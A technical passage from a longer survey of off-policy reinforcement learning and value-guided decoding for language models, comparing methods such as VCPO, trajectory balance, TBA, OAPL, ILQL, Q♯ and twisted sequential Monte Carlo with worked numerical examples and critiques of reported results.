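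Masking goes further and drops a response or token whose ratio is too extreme. In one of Huang and colleagues' tests, a masking rule removed every response, leaving nothing to train on.

PPO and GRPO calculate a separate ratio for each token instead of multiplying the ratios together. Each ratio corrects for how likely the current policy is to choose that token, but not for how likely it is to have produced the text before it, so the average is biased even before any clipping. GSPO uses the geometric mean of the token ratios over the response, which in the example above is 1.01 instead of 21,000. This makes the weights much less extreme, but they no longer make the average correct.

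Ritter and colleagues note that clipping also can't undo a large step. When the policy starts out equal to the older copy, every ratio is 1 and nothing is clipped, so the first update can already move the policy far from that copy.

Huang and colleagues tracked one such failure while training Qwen2.5-7B on competition mathematics with samples up to 10 steps old. They truncated at the level of whole responses with a cap of 8, which had delayed collapse longer than the other truncation and masking rules they tried. The ESS declined and then collapsed. The KL divergence between the current policy and the one generating the samples then rose sharply, and both the reward and accuracy on held-out problems dropped sharply.

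### Repairing the policy gradient

Their method, Variance Controlled Policy Optimization (VCPO), keeps the truncated ratios and adds two changes. The first reduces the learning rate when the ESS is low:

η_eff = η × √( ρ_off / ρ_on )

Here ρ_off is the ESS of the current batch divided by its size, and ρ_on is the same quantity measured once at the start, on nearly on-policy data. If ρ_off falls to a quarter of ρ_on, the step is half as long. The program uses the untruncated ratios for this calculation because truncation would hide a fall in ESS.

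The second change is a new baseline. Instead of the group's mean reward, VCPO subtracts

b = Σ wᵢ² ‖gᵢ‖² Rᵢ / Σ wᵢ² ‖gᵢ‖²

where Rᵢ is a response's reward and ‖gᵢ‖ is the size of the gradient of its log-probability. Suppose a batch has one right answer with ratio 4 and one wrong answer with ratio 1, and their gradients are equally large. With the mean reward of 0.5 as baseline, their contributions are weighted by 2 and −0.5, so the right answer dominates. The new baseline is 16/17, which changes the weights to 0.24 and −0.94. With exact ratios a fixed baseline affects only the noise, but with truncated ratios it also shifts the average update, as a wrong log Z does in off-policy trajectory balance.

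Calculating a separate gradient size for each response would normally require a second backward pass, doubling the time spent on backward passes. Huang and colleagues instead accumulate two sums during a single pass and combine them once the baseline is known, which lengthens each step by 19%.

VCPO closely matched synchronous training on all three tasks in the table. Countdown consists of arithmetic puzzles, and in the AIME run the model can call external tools up to five times per problem.

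| Test | Delay with VCPO | Accuracy, synchronous | Accuracy, VCPO | GPU hours, synchronous | GPU hours, VCPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown | 10 steps | 38.4% | 41.9% | 143.2 | 89.6 |
| MATH-500 | 10 steps | 72.0% | 71.6% | 134.4 | 92.8 |
| AIME 2025 | 2 steps | 26.7% | 27.8% | 420.2 | 168.9 |

The paper's headline speedup of 2.5 times comes from the AIME result, and is partly due to comparing 220 steps with 300. Per step, the asynchronous run reduced GPU hours by a factor of about 1.8. The AIME exam has only 30 problems, so the difference in accuracy is a third of one problem.

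Plain truncation collapsed with a delay of just two steps in the AIME test, where responses could be up to 12,000 tokens long and include tool output. We would expect this because the ratios multiply over the length of a response. The delay tolerated on short mathematics problems is therefore a poor guide to the delay tolerated on long ones.

In a stress test, VCPO remained stable with samples up to 128 steps old and again matched the synchronous run. Huang and colleagues report that the speedup had levelled off by 10 steps, so tolerating older samples doesn't make this kind of training faster.

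Right and wrong answers also need different treatment when samples are old. Arnal and colleagues (2025), in *Asymmetric REINFORCE for Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning*, find that on-policy updates can safely use both, while off-policy updates do better when they emphasize positive rewards more than negative ones. One reason is that REINFORCE without an importance ratio pushes down a wrong answer in the buffer equally hard each time it comes up, even after the policy has stopped writing it. The answer's log-probability can fall without limit, and because all responses share the same model weights, this damages other responses too. Upward pushes are limited because no probability can exceed 1.

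*Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) also stresses the balance between positive and negative examples. In its tests on GSM8K and MATH, the method continued to improve reasoning after the policy had moved far from the behaviour policy, and did so better than PPO, direct preference optimisation and plain REINFORCE. It needs no KL penalty for stability. Policy gradients can therefore be modified to work considerably better with old data.

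### Losses that need no ratio

Trajectory balance takes another approach. Instead of reweighting the old samples so that they resemble new ones, it states what the log-probability of each response should be and penalises the error. Several methods do this with the same squared loss, which is easiest to compare in its Trust-PCL form:

L(y) = ( β log( π(y|x) / π₀(y|x) ) − ( r(x, y) − V(x) ) )²

Here π₀ is the reference policy for the KL penalty, and V(x) = β log Z(x). The loss fits the policy's log-probabilities to the rewards by regression. The equation inside the brackets should hold for every response, whichever policy wrote it, so the loss has the correct minimum without an importance ratio.

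If π₀ is the behaviour policy, a ratio between two policies still appears, but only inside a logarithm. The response whose ratio is 21,000 contributes log 21,000, or about 10, so its gradient is larger than the others, but not by several orders of magnitude. The gradient also shrinks as a response nears its intended probability, so training no longer keeps lowering the probability of old wrong answers indefinitely.

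The methods differ in their choice of π₀ and V.

| Method | π₀ | V(x) |
|---|---|---|
| Trajectory balance with a batch average | Fixed reference model | Average of r − β log(π/π_ref) over the batch |
| Kimi K2 | Policy that generated the responses | Average reward in the group |
| OAPL | Policy that generated the responses | β log of the average of exp(r/β) in the group |

Kimi K2, a language model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, is trained with a loss that uses the average reward to estimate V, as its predecessor k1.5 was. Ritter and colleagues list this loss among those most similar to the loss in their own method, OAPL (Optimal Advantage-based Policy Optimization with Lagged Inference policy), and say the two differ in how they estimate V.

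The choice of V affects how much the loss changes the probability of each response. For a group of eight responses with one right answer, rewards of 0 and 1, and β = 0.1, OAPL's formula gives V = 0.79. Under the equation in the loss, the right answer should then become e^2.08, or about 8, times as likely as it was under the old policy, and a wrong answer about 2,800 times less likely. These changes are consistent if one in eight of the old policy's responses is right, since right answers would then make up almost all of the new policy's output.

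The average reward is only 0.125. With this as V, a right answer should become about 6,300 times as likely and a wrong answer about 3.5 times less likely. No policy can do both, because right answers already have a total probability of 1/8. If the probabilities of all right answers rise by one factor and those of all wrong answers fall by another, the best compromise makes 80% of responses right, compared with 99.97% under the exact target. Using the average reward therefore keeps each round closer to the policy that generated the data. This isn't necessarily a fault, because the next round starts from the improved policy and smaller changes may help stability. However, the optimum of a single round with such a loss is not the distribution in the usual formula.

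OAPL's estimate is an average over samples from π₀, so all the responses in a group must come from that policy. Ritter and colleagues therefore empty the buffer whenever they copy the new weights to the generating program. Trajectory balance can mix samples from many policies because its reference model never changes and each response implies a value of log Z on its own.

### What the data must cover

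These losses have the right minimum only if the samples cover the target distribution. Bartoldson and colleagues require full support, meaning every response has some probability of being sampled. A language model sampling at ordinary settings gives every token some probability, so this condition nearly always holds in theory. But a real buffer is finite, and most responses never enter it.

In the three-response example with β = 0.5, the target probabilities of A, B and C are 0.24, 0.51 and 0.25. Suppose the buffer contains only A and B, and the program replaces log Z with a batch average. The loss is zero whenever the policy makes B 2.1 times as likely as A, because A and B then imply the same value of log Z. A policy with probabilities of 0.10, 0.21 and 0.69 therefore has zero loss, even though it gives C nearly three times its target probability. The loss would still be zero if C were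 gibberish.

Knowing the true Z would fix the probabilities of A and B at the right values and leave 0.25 for everything outside the buffer, but it wouldn't determine how a language model divides that 0.25 among texts it has never been trained on. Fresh samples solve this problem quickly, because a policy that writes C 69% of the time will soon produce it and be trained to lower its probability. This is a good reason to keep recent samples in the mix even when the loss doesn't need them in theory.

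Small groups cause another difficulty for OAPL. If the old policy answers correctly once in 1,000 times and β is 0.1, the correct V is about 0.31. More than 99% of groups of eight contain no right answer, and for them the estimate is 0, so the loss trains the policy to keep the old policy's probabilities for those responses. In the rare group with one right answer, the estimate is 0.79, and the answer's target probability is eight times its old value, whereas the exact target is 956 times. A group of G responses can never produce a target increase of more than G-fold, so a rare solution must be sampled in several rounds to become common. Ritter and colleagues claim only that the estimate converges as the group grows.

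A real network fits best the responses it trains on most, so drawing high-reward responses from the buffer more often affects what it learns. This is how replay contributed to the prefix collapse that Wang and colleagues observed. The same sampling wouldn't move the minimum of the loss for a perfectly flexible policy with full coverage.

### Trajectory Balance with Asynchrony

Bartoldson and colleagues built Trajectory Balance with Asynchrony (TBA), a complete training system that exploits the freedom to train on text from older or other policies. One processor, the trainer, updates the policy. All the others are searchers, which only generate and grade responses. Using so many processors as searchers is unusual, but it suits a loss that can use almost anything they produce.

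Each searcher has its own delayed copy of the policy. The searcher draws prompts, generates several responses to each, scores them, and stores them in a local buffer with the training step its policy copy came from. Every k training steps, the system briefly pauses, moves the contents of the local buffers into a shared one, and sends the latest weights to the searchers. If the same response appears twice, the buffer keeps only the more recent entry. The searchers generate more responses per prompt than the trainer needs for one update, partly because independent samples are often duplicates.

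The trainer then draws a batch of prompts with K responses each and applies the trajectory-balance loss, using the batch average in place of log Z. To reduce noise, Bartoldson and colleagues use more responses per prompt than usual (for example, 20 where a comparable method uses 4) and compensate with fewer prompts.

For each prompt, with probability m, the trainer uses responses that arrived at the latest exchange. Otherwise, it samples from the whole buffer according to reward, either favouring high rewards or sampling evenly across high and low ones. Sampling only the highest-reward responses would risk mode collapse.

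Training isn't fully on-policy even when m = 1. If k is 10, a searcher that received its weights at step 0 sends its responses at step 10, and the trainer may use them as late as step 19. In general, the "recent" samples are up to 2k − 1 updates old, while a sample drawn by reward can be almost as old as the training run.

### What TBA gained on mathematics and summaries

The first task was GSM8K, a collection of primary-school word problems. The starting model, RhoMath-1B, answered 40.3% of the test problems correctly after supervised training. In the March 2025 version of the paper, Bartoldson and colleagues report that TBA trained almost 50 times faster than VinePPO, the only method with comparable accuracy. VinePPO's accuracy is hard to match, but its speed is easy to beat because it generates many extra completions from the middle of each solution to judge individual steps.

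Asynchronous Online DPO is the better baseline. It generates pairs of responses, uses a reward model to pick the better one, and trains on the comparison. The study behind it, *Faster, More Efficient RLHF through Off-Policy Asynchronous Learning*, found that this loss was the most robust to old samples of those it tested, and that it was more robust with larger policies. The March version reports a 1.8% gain in accuracy and a 1.5 times speedup over Asynchronous Online DPO. Data Party THU's summary of the later version, *How Bengio’s TBA Decouples Sampling and Learning to Speed Up LLM RL*, gives the accuracy gain as 1.2 to 1.8%, so the original figure is best read as the upper end.

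The second task was to summarise Reddit posts from the standard TL;DR dataset. The measure of quality was the win rate, the share of comparisons that a policy's summaries won according to a separate reward model with 6.7 billion parameters. With a policy of 410 million parameters, TBA and PPO both reached 0.86, Online DPO reached 0.85, and RLOO, a version of REINFORCE that uses the other responses as a baseline, reached 0.82. All four had drifted about equally far from the reference model. TBA therefore matched the best on-policy result.

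The main gain was speed. The March version gives a speedup of about 5 times over asynchronous Online DPO, and the later summary gives 3.8 to 5.3 times for policies from 410 million to 2.8 billion parameters. In the abstract of the NeurIPS 2025 version, Bartoldson and colleagues claim speedups of at least 4 times across their tasks.

These comparisons test whole systems. TBA changed several things at once: the loss, how work is divided among processors, the number of responses per prompt and the replay rule. Many of the figures for competing methods also come from earlier papers. We can't tell how much of the speed is due to trajectory balance without a run that uses a well-corrected policy gradient with the same searchers and buffer.

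The published version comes closer to such a test by adding experiments with Qwen 2.5 at 7 billion parameters and comparing the method with Dr. GRPO, a variant of GRPO that drops some of its rescaling. According to Data Party THU, a simplified form of TBA trained more smoothly than Dr. GRPO when samples were 10 steps old. This agrees with Huang and colleagues' finding that ordinary policy gradients have trouble at this delay, but it does not show how a variance-controlled policy gradient would have done.

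### How much recent data does it need?

Bartoldson and colleagues varied m on the summarisation task in the March version, with everything else unchanged.

| Share of prompts with recent samples (m) | Win rate |
|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.67 |
| 0.5 | 0.82 |
| 0.6 | 0.80 |

They conclude that on-policy updates are the most effective, but that a fair amount of older data does little harm as long as recent samples are included. The table supports the second claim better than the first, since the highest value of m did not give the highest win rate.

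The drop from 0.82 to 0.67 is very large for such a small change in m, so it is unlikely to reflect a smooth loss of quality as samples age. Training may become unstable below some value of m, or this may be one unlucky run. The samples that aren't recent are also chosen by reward, so a low m could hurt because the samples are old or because high rewards are over-represented among them. Drawing old samples without regard to reward would separate these two explanations.

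Either way, the result shows that a policy trained mostly on old data may not reach the minimum of the trajectory balance loss, even though that minimum is correct on old data. A plausible reason, as in the example with the missing response C, is that probability the policy has moved to texts outside the buffer stays uncorrected until someone samples from the policy.

### Hundreds of updates behind

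Ritter and colleagues report the longest delay. In their coding experiments, the training policy was up to about 400 updates ahead of the policy that generated its data, and they used no importance ratio. On the LiveCodeBench benchmark, the resulting model matched or outperformed DeepCoder, a public model trained with GRPO and several refinements, and needed about a third as many generated responses. On problems from three mathematics competitions, OAPL did better than a version of GRPO that used importance ratios.

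For the mathematics comparison, Ritter and colleagues averaged the highest accuracy that each of three runs reached at any point. This favors a method whose accuracy fluctuates more, because it gets a higher maximum by chance. It also raises both methods' scores, because the best point was chosen using the test problems themselves. The advantage may well be real, but the plotted difference is not a reliable estimate of its size.

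They describe 400 steps as 100 times further off-policy than earlier approaches. That is true relative to the delays of a few steps common in practice, but 400 steps is about three times VCPO's 128.

The damage from training on older text depends on how far the policy has moved, not on how many updates it took, so counting steps can mislead. OAPL's loss restrains this movement by pulling the policy toward a fixed target between exchanges of weights. The target is the generating policy's probabilities multiplied by exp(r/β) and rescaled. With rewards of 0 and 1 and a fraction p of right answers, no response is more than 1/p times as likely under the target as under the generating policy. If one in eight answers is right, the importance ratio at the target is at most 8, whether the policy took 10 steps or 400 to get there. Huang and colleagues' policy gradient has no KL penalty, so nothing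 in its objective limits how far the policy drifts between exchanges.

The long delay may also protect diversity. Each exchange of weights makes the improved policy the new starting point, and repeated rounds push toward the highest rewards alone, as with Kimi K2. A longer delay means fewer rounds. Ritter and colleagues found that entropy did not collapse, and that the chance of at least one success in k attempts improved for every k from 1 to 256. They attribute this partly to the infrequent exchanges. A model that had only concentrated on the solutions it already produced most often would be expected to improve at k = 1 but do worse at k = 256.

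Fawkes and Hartford's language-model experiments with f-trajectory balance, described earlier, fall in between.

| Method | Kind of loss | Delay tested | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truncated importance sampling | Policy gradient | 2 steps with tools, 10 to 12 on shorter problems | Collapsed |
| Simplified TBA | Regression | 10 steps | Smoother training than Dr. GRPO |
| f-trajectory balance | Regression | 50 steps | Trained on several models; PPO inconsistent |
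| VCPO | Policy gradient | 128 steps | Matched synchronous training |
| OAPL | Regression | About 400 steps | Matched or exceeded DeepCoder |

The methods cannot be ranked from the table because the models, learning rates, response lengths and tasks all differ. The results do show that an ordinary policy gradient with truncated ratios can fail within a few steps, and that regression losses still work well in settings where it fails. VCPO is the main reason not to draw a stronger conclusion, because it shows that a policy gradient can also tolerate a delay of more than a hundred steps if it makes smaller updates when its gradient estimate is poor.

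None of these studies compares VCPO with a regression loss under the same conditions. Huang and colleagues tested it against other policy gradients and numerical fixes, while Ritter and colleagues mainly compared their method with GRPO and standard importance ratios. The regression losses are simpler in practice, since they need neither the ratios nor the individual gradient sizes that VCPO computes. It is still unclear whether they also train better models than a well-corrected policy gradient. The choice may matter little for speed, since the benefit of asynchrony had levelled off by 10 steps in Huang and colleagues' system. Tolerating longer delays is more useful when each response takes a lot of compute to generate or good responses are rare, because training can then reuse the same data for longer.

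## Steering a frozen model with a learned value function

Samples go stale when training changes the policy that produced them. Value-guided decoding keeps the language model's weights frozen, so a second network, called a value network, can keep learning from the same samples. The value network learns to predict how well a partly written response will turn out. The method uses these predictions to adjust the frozen model's next-token probabilities.

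### The soft value of a prefix

The frozen model serves as the reference model. As the opening section explained, the target's next-token probabilities depend on the average of exp(r/β) over all the ways the reference model might finish the response. The soft value converts that average back to the scale of the reward:

V(s) = β log E[ exp(r(x, y)/β) ], with y drawn from the reference model's continuations of s

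The prefix s consists of the prompt and the tokens written so far. V(s) lies between the average and the highest reward of the continuations, approaching the average as β grows and the highest as β shrinks. Before the first token, V(s) equals β log Z(x).

The target multiplies the reference model's probability for the next token a by the ratio of this average after the token to the average before it. The average for a prefix s is exp(V(s)/β), so with sa for the prefix with a appended, the rule becomes

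π*(a|s) = π_ref(a|s) exp( (V(sa) − V(s)) / β )

A token therefore becomes more likely if it raises the value and less likely if it lowers the value. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025) base the decoding method in *Q♯* on this rule, which they trace to earlier work.

The value also has a direct translation into GFlowNet terms. The flow through s is the total weight of the texts that begin with s. That is the reference model's probability of writing s times the average of exp(r/β) over its continuations, so F(s) = π_ref(s|x) exp(V(s)/β), and

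V(s) = β [ log F(s) − log π_ref(s|x) ]

The value of a prefix is β times the log of the ratio between its flow and its probability under the reference model. Substituting this value into the detailed-balance condition for text, F(s) π(a|s) = F(sa), gives back the next-token rule. *Generative Flow Networks as Entropy-Regularized RL* (Tiapkin, Morozov and colleagues, 2023) gives equations for an entropy bonus without a reference model. If the bonus has strength 1 and the final reward is log R, the value of a text prefix is log F(s).

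Suppose a model is partway through a solution to a math problem and has three candidates for the next token. The reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and β is 0.5. If a fraction p of the continuations after a token reach the right answer, exp(V/β) is 1 − p + 7.39p.

| Next token | Reference probability | Right answers after it | exp(V/β) | V | Reference × exp(V/β) | Target probability |
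|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "So" | 0.6 | 10% | 1.64 | 0.25 | 0.98 | 0.34 |
| "But" | 0.3 | 50% | 4.19 | 0.72 | 1.26 | 0.43 |
| "Wait" | 0.1 | 90% | 6.75 | 0.95 | 0.68 | 0.23 |

The products in the sixth column add up to 2.92, which is exp(V/β) for the prefix before the token, so the prefix has a value of 0.54. The program can skip computing V(s) and rescale the products to add up to one.

### Average reward instead of soft value

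Two well-known methods use the average reward of the continuations in place of the soft value. *Controlled Decoding from Language Models* (Mudgal, Lee and colleagues, 2023) uses an objective for which this is correct. The objective steers one token at a time and assumes that the reference model will write everything after it. Mudgal, Lee and colleagues note that this is more restrictive than the usual objective for whole responses. *Value Augmented Sampling for Language Model Alignment and Personalization* (Han, Shenfeld and colleagues, 2024) presents the same rule as the solution for whole responses, but Zhou and colleagues dispute this.

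The example supports Zhou and colleagues, especially when β is small. At β = 0.1, the target probabilities for "So", "But" and "Wait" are 0.20, 0.50 and 0.30. If the rule uses average rewards instead, "Wait" gets 0.95 and "So" gets only 0.002. The target can keep "So" at 0.20 because steering continues after it, and nearly all responses that begin with it will still end correctly. The average-reward rule therefore moves further from the reference model than necessary.

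Ranking tokens by average reward can also favor the wrong token. Suppose one token always leads to a reward of 0.5, while another leads to a reward of 1 in 40% of continuations and 0 in the rest. Their average rewards are 0.5 and 0.4, but at β = 0.1 their soft values are 0.5 and 0.91, because later steering can pick out the continuations with a reward of 1.

### Learning the value from stored text

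The simplest training method labels every prefix of a stored response with the response's final reward and trains the network to predict that label. With a squared loss, the best prediction is the average final reward of responses that start with that prefix. An earlier method, FUDGE (2021), also labels prefixes by how the text ends. Such labels are noisy because a good prefix can lead to a bad response by chance.

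Mudgal and colleagues' alternative, CD-Q, trains the network's value for a prefix toward the average of its own predictions one token later, weighted by the reference model's next-token probabilities. It uses the reward itself only at the end of the response. The average doesn't depend on which token comes next in the stored text, so the text can come from any source, but training requires running the reference model. Han and colleagues mix the two kinds of label.

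*Offline RL for Natural Language Generation with Implicit Language Q Learning* (Snell, Kostrikov and colleagues, 2022) had already introduced implicit language Q-learning (ILQL), which learns from a fixed dataset without generating any text. ILQL predicts a value Q(s, a) for each next token a and a value V(s) for each prefix s. It trains Q toward the immediate reward plus the next prefix's V. It trains V toward the Q of the stored tokens, using a squared loss that weights errors by τ when V is too low and by 1 − τ when V is too high. If half of the stored tokens after a prefix have a Q of 1 and half have a Q of 0, V settles at 0.5 for τ = 0.5 and at 0.9 for τ = 0.9. With τ above 0.5, V therefore gives more weight to the best continuations, as the soft value does. At decoding time, ILQL takes a model fine-tuned on the same data and multiplies its token probabilities by the exponential of a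 multiple of Q − V.

Snell and colleagues illustrate why this matters with film reviews. In their example, most reviews that begin "The movie wasn't" are negative, but the most positive ones also begin that way. A method based on averages avoids the opening, while ILQL can learn to use it.

In the main dialogue test, a small GPT-2 model asked questions about a hidden image and lost a point for each turn until another model could identify the image from the answers. Two variants also deducted two points for each uninformative answer.

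| Method | Standard reward | Penalty for "yes" or "no" | Penalty for a wider set of brief answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| ILQL | −5.21 | −5.57 | −6.57 |
| Guidance by average reward | −5.14 | −5.91 | −7.63 |
| Fine-tuning on the best dialogues | −5.07 | −7.48 | −9.13 |
| Fine-tuning on all dialogues | −5.25 | −10.85 | −15.16 |

ILQL gained nothing on the standard reward, for which the human dialogues were already close to optimal. ILQL did best when the reward included the penalties, but guidance by average reward achieved most of the same improvement over ordinary fine-tuning.

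In the same paper, ILQL models trained to write Reddit comments that earn upvotes scored 9.83 and 10 out of 10 according to a network that predicts upvotes. On a separate toxicity scale of 0, −5 and −10, they averaged −5.00 with a standard error of 0.00. Nearly every comment must have scored exactly −5, "moderately toxic", which suggests that the models had settled on one kind of comment.

Zhou and colleagues' method, also called Q♯, learns the soft value by predicting the distribution of final rewards. When rewards are either 0 or 1, the probability of success determines this distribution, and the program can compute V from that probability for any β. Predicting the distribution also avoids training on exp(r/β), which is either 1 or about 22,000 at β = 0.1. *Selective Safety Steering via Value-Filtered Decoding* (2026) uses the same kind of value, the probability that the finished response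 will be safe.

Zhou and colleagues report that Q♯ achieves higher accuracy on the GSM8K mathematics problems than either average-reward method, with a smaller KL divergence from the reference model. They also tested a path-finding task in which the pre-trained model had learned to guess the first step. Q♯ and controlled decoding both came close to perfect accuracy on this task, while REINFORCE never did better than guessing. The advantage over REINFORCE there therefore doesn't depend on using the soft value.

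### Choosing tokens or blocks

Value-augmented sampling (VAS), a method from Han and colleagues, runs the value network on the k most likely tokens under the frozen model and gives all other tokens the average of those k values. They tested it on summaries with a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model and k = 20. GPT-4, acting as judge, chose VAS over PPO in 60.1% of comparisons and over the best of 128 ordinary samples in 49.1%.

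VAS uses much more compute per response than a model trained with PPO, so Han and colleagues also gave the PPO model a tree search with the same compute. VAS still won 57.0% of comparisons. Their chat experiment provides less evidence about PPO, because they never got PPO to train stably on that dataset.

Mudgal and colleagues tried steering the model one token at a time and one block at a time. In the blockwise version, the frozen model writes K candidate blocks of up to 32 tokens, and the program keeps the one with the highest value and continues from there. They first used response length as the reward because it is easy to measure. With a small PaLM 2 model, choosing among 6 blocks gave about the same length and KL divergence as choosing the best of 50 complete responses.

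Helpfulness and harmlessness were harder to improve. Steering one token at a time gave little improvement over the baselines, while steering in blocks helped substantially but didn't match choosing among complete responses. The value networks agreed with human preferences on only 63% of test pairs, compared with 71% for the reward model that supplied their labels. Larger blocks worked better, perhaps because a noisy value network can rank whole blocks more reliably than single tokens.

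### Correcting the value with several partial samples

Ordinary value-guided decoding can't go back on a token that it chose because of a wrong value. Twisted sequential Monte Carlo instead extends K partial responses side by side and periodically drops some and copies others. Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2024), in *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo*, train a network to estimate exp(V/β) for each prefix, up to a constant. They call this estimate the twist, ψ(s). After drawing a token a from some distribution q, the program gives each partial response the weight

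w = [ π_ref(a|s) / q(a|s) ] × ψ(sa) / ψ(s)

It then draws K partial responses from the current ones, with replacement and in proportion to their weights. At the end of the response, the true exp(r/β) replaces the twist.

In the three-token example at β = 0.5, suppose the reference model extends ten copies of the prefix, six with "So", three with "But" and one with "Wait". Their weights are 0.56, 1.44 and 2.31, so resampling leaves on average 3.4 copies with "So", 4.3 with "But" and 2.3 with "Wait", which are the target's proportions.

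Drawing tokens directly from the guided probabilities is more efficient. Whichever token the program draws, the weight is then the sum of π_ref(a|s) ψ(sa) over all next tokens, divided by ψ(s). It equals 1 if the twists are consistent. Suppose instead that the network estimated ψ(s) as 5 when the sum is only 2.92. Earlier steps would have reached this prefix about 1.7 times too often. The weight of 0.58 corrects for that, but ordinary value-guided decoding discards it.

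Because the last weight uses the true reward, the samples approach the target as K grows, even if the twists are poor. With a small K, poor twists can still eliminate every partial response that would have earned a high reward. Zhao and colleagues therefore train the twists with a forward KL loss, which penalises giving too little weight to prefixes that the target often produces.

In one test, a 33-million-parameter story model was used to generate stories that a classifier rated more than 99% likely to be toxic. Finding one by ordinary sampling can take hundreds of thousands of attempts. Reweighting partial responses by learned twists produced nearly exact samples from the target distribution, and drawing tokens from the guided probabilities achieved this with orders of magnitude fewer partial responses. With guided tokens, resampling during generation made no difference, so most of the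 benefit came from good twists.

Zhao and colleagues also measured how close guided decoding comes to the target without resampling. They compared it with two fine-tuning methods, PPO, which minimises reverse KL, and distributional policy gradient, which minimises forward KL. Each cell gives reverse KL, then forward KL, and lower is better.

| Method | Toxic stories | One-star reviews | Text leading to a given ending |
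|---|---|---|---|
| Guided decoding, twists trained with forward KL | 1.11, 1.07 | 0.55, 0.47 | 23.93, 8.87 |
| Distributional policy gradient | 1.09, 1.12 | 0.72, 0.57 | 13.27, 4.90 |
| PPO | 0.98, 1.32 | 1.04, 0.87 | 19.37, 14.07 |

Guided decoding came closest to the target on the review task, while distributional policy gradient came closest on the given-ending task, where exact samples from the target were available for training. Keeping the weights frozen is therefore not generally more accurate. All these models were small, and the given-ending task used passages of only 15 tokens.

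### Prefixes unlike the training data

A value network is trained on text from the reference model or a dataset, but guidance steers decoding toward prefixes that are rare in that text. The rule also divides the network's errors by β. If the network overestimates one token's value by 0.1, that token becomes 2.7 times too likely relative to the others at β = 0.1, and about 22,000 times too likely at β = 0.01. With tens of thousands of candidate tokens, a few large overestimates are likely.

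Snell and colleagues found that errors in the Q-values can make the program choose tokens that almost never occur in the data, even though the fine-tuned model gives those tokens small probabilities. They add a small loss term that lowers the Q-values of tokens absent from the data. VAS has a similar safeguard, since a token outside the top k can't receive an extreme value.

Q♯ collects new training data starting from prefixes that the guided model generates. The guided model generates a response up to a random point, the reference model finishes it, and the final reward becomes the label for the prefixes from that point on. The labels are correct for the soft value because the reference model generated the continuation.

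More training data also helps. When Han and colleagues tripled the training set from 32,000 to 96,000 examples, the value network's error fell from 0.85 to 0.68 and the reward of the guided responses rose from 0.29 to 0.41.

Other recent work changes the sampler. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (2025) studies backtracking, which lets a sampler delete tokens it has already written. *The Missing Piece in Pre-trained Model Evaluation* (2026) scores only complete responses, so it needs no predictions about prefixes. Its decoder aims at the same KL-regularised target and only needs to sample responses and new endings from the frozen model.

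### Costs and flexibility compared with fine-tuning

Fine-tuning and training a model to sample a posterior directly both do their search during training, while value-guided decoding must search again for every response. The table gives the approximate number of network passes per token of the finished response, based on how each method works.

| Method | Passes through the language model | Passes through the value or reward network |
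|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned policy | 1 | 0 |
| ILQL | 1 | 1 |
| VAS with k = 20 | 1 | 20 |
| Controlled decoding with 6 blocks | 6 | 6 |
| Best of 128 | 128 | 128 |

If the value network is as large as the language model, VAS takes about 21 times the compute of a fine-tuned policy. With a 1-billion-parameter network guiding a 7-billion-parameter model, this falls to about 4 times. Han and colleagues found that the smaller network gave worse results, but the responses it guided still beat the unguided model's in 68% of comparisons. Zhou and colleagues guided a 70-billion-parameter model with a 1-billion-parameter network, which makes the relative compute much lower.

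A developer can change the strength of the steering without retraining, whereas a fine-tuned policy needs a separate training run for each strength. For example, Han and colleagues smoothly changed the average length of responses by adjusting one number.

Average rewards also make it easy to combine goals, because the average of a sum is the sum of the averages. Mudgal and colleagues added a value for helpfulness and harmlessness to one for length. This kept responses from growing longer but somewhat reduced their helpfulness and harmlessness. Soft values don't add in the same way. Suppose half of a prefix's continuations are accurate but long and the other half are short but wrong, with a reward of 1 for accuracy and 1 for brevity. At β = 0.1, each soft value is 0.93, but the soft value of the combined reward is 1, not 1.86, because no continuation gets both rewards.

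Token-level guidance requires only a model's next-token probabilities, not access to its weights as fine-tuning does. Han and colleagues demonstrated this on GPT-3.5, using the five most likely tokens that OpenAI's interface returned at each step. The task was to search for homes by writing calls to a program. With one example in the prompt, guidance from a 1-billion-parameter value network raised the success rate from 62.8% to 84.5%. Blockwise selection requires only the ability to sample continuations of a given prefix.

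A value network can sometimes be reused with a model other than the one it was trained for. In theory, changing the reference model changes every value, because the continuations change. But Mudgal and colleagues used their value networks with two other PaLM 2 models without retraining, and the results still matched those from choosing the best of several complete responses.

A value function can also guide a model that has been fine-tuned. Mudgal and colleagues applied their value network to a model fine-tuned with direct preference optimisation, and using 8 candidate blocks worked about as well as guiding the original model with 32. *KARL* (2026) applies value guidance to an agent trained with reinforcement learning to write search queries, summaries and answers. A 4-billion-parameter value network picks the best candidate at each step. This guided search runs several times, and the final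 answer is chosen by a vote or by the highest value.

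## Sampling text that meets a condition

Hu and colleagues trained GFlowNets for tasks in which the text has to meet a condition: a story's missing middle must lead to a given ending, a sentence must contain a certain word, or a line of reasoning must reach a known answer. Unlike value-guided decoding, this approach doesn't run a new search for every response.

### Why writing from left to right falls short

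In one of their examples, a story opens with "The cat was hungry" and ends with "Now the cat is sleepy, not hungry", and the sentence in between is missing. Call the opening x, the missing middle m and the ending e. A language model can write a middle after the opening, but its probabilities at that point take no account of the ending. Bayes' rule does:

π_ref(m|x, e) = π_ref(m|x) × π_ref(e|x, m) / π_ref(e|x)

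Suppose only three middles are possible, with the following invented probabilities.

| Middle | Probability after the opening | Probability of the ending after it | Product | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| She cried at the door | 0.6 | 0.0001 | 0.00006 | 0.025 |
| She fell asleep | 0.3 | 0.001 | 0.0003 | 0.127 |
| She ate a mouse | 0.1 | 0.02 | 0.002 | 0.847 |

Writing from left to right, the model produces "She ate a mouse" 10% of the time, although its posterior probability is 85%. Sampling the posterior one token at a time would again require the impossible sum over completions.

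A constraint, such as the earlier example of a chatbot that must never swear, works the same way. If the constraint is a matter of degree, a classifier's score can replace the 0 or 1 that multiplies the reference model's probability. If a sentence has to end with a particular word, a model that doesn't account for this until the last moment may have no natural way to finish.

Reasoning fits the same formula if x is a question, e its answer and m the chain of thought, the text a model writes before answering. The probability of the answer is then a sum over all possible chains:

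π_ref(e|x) = Σ π_ref(m|x) × π_ref(e|x, m)

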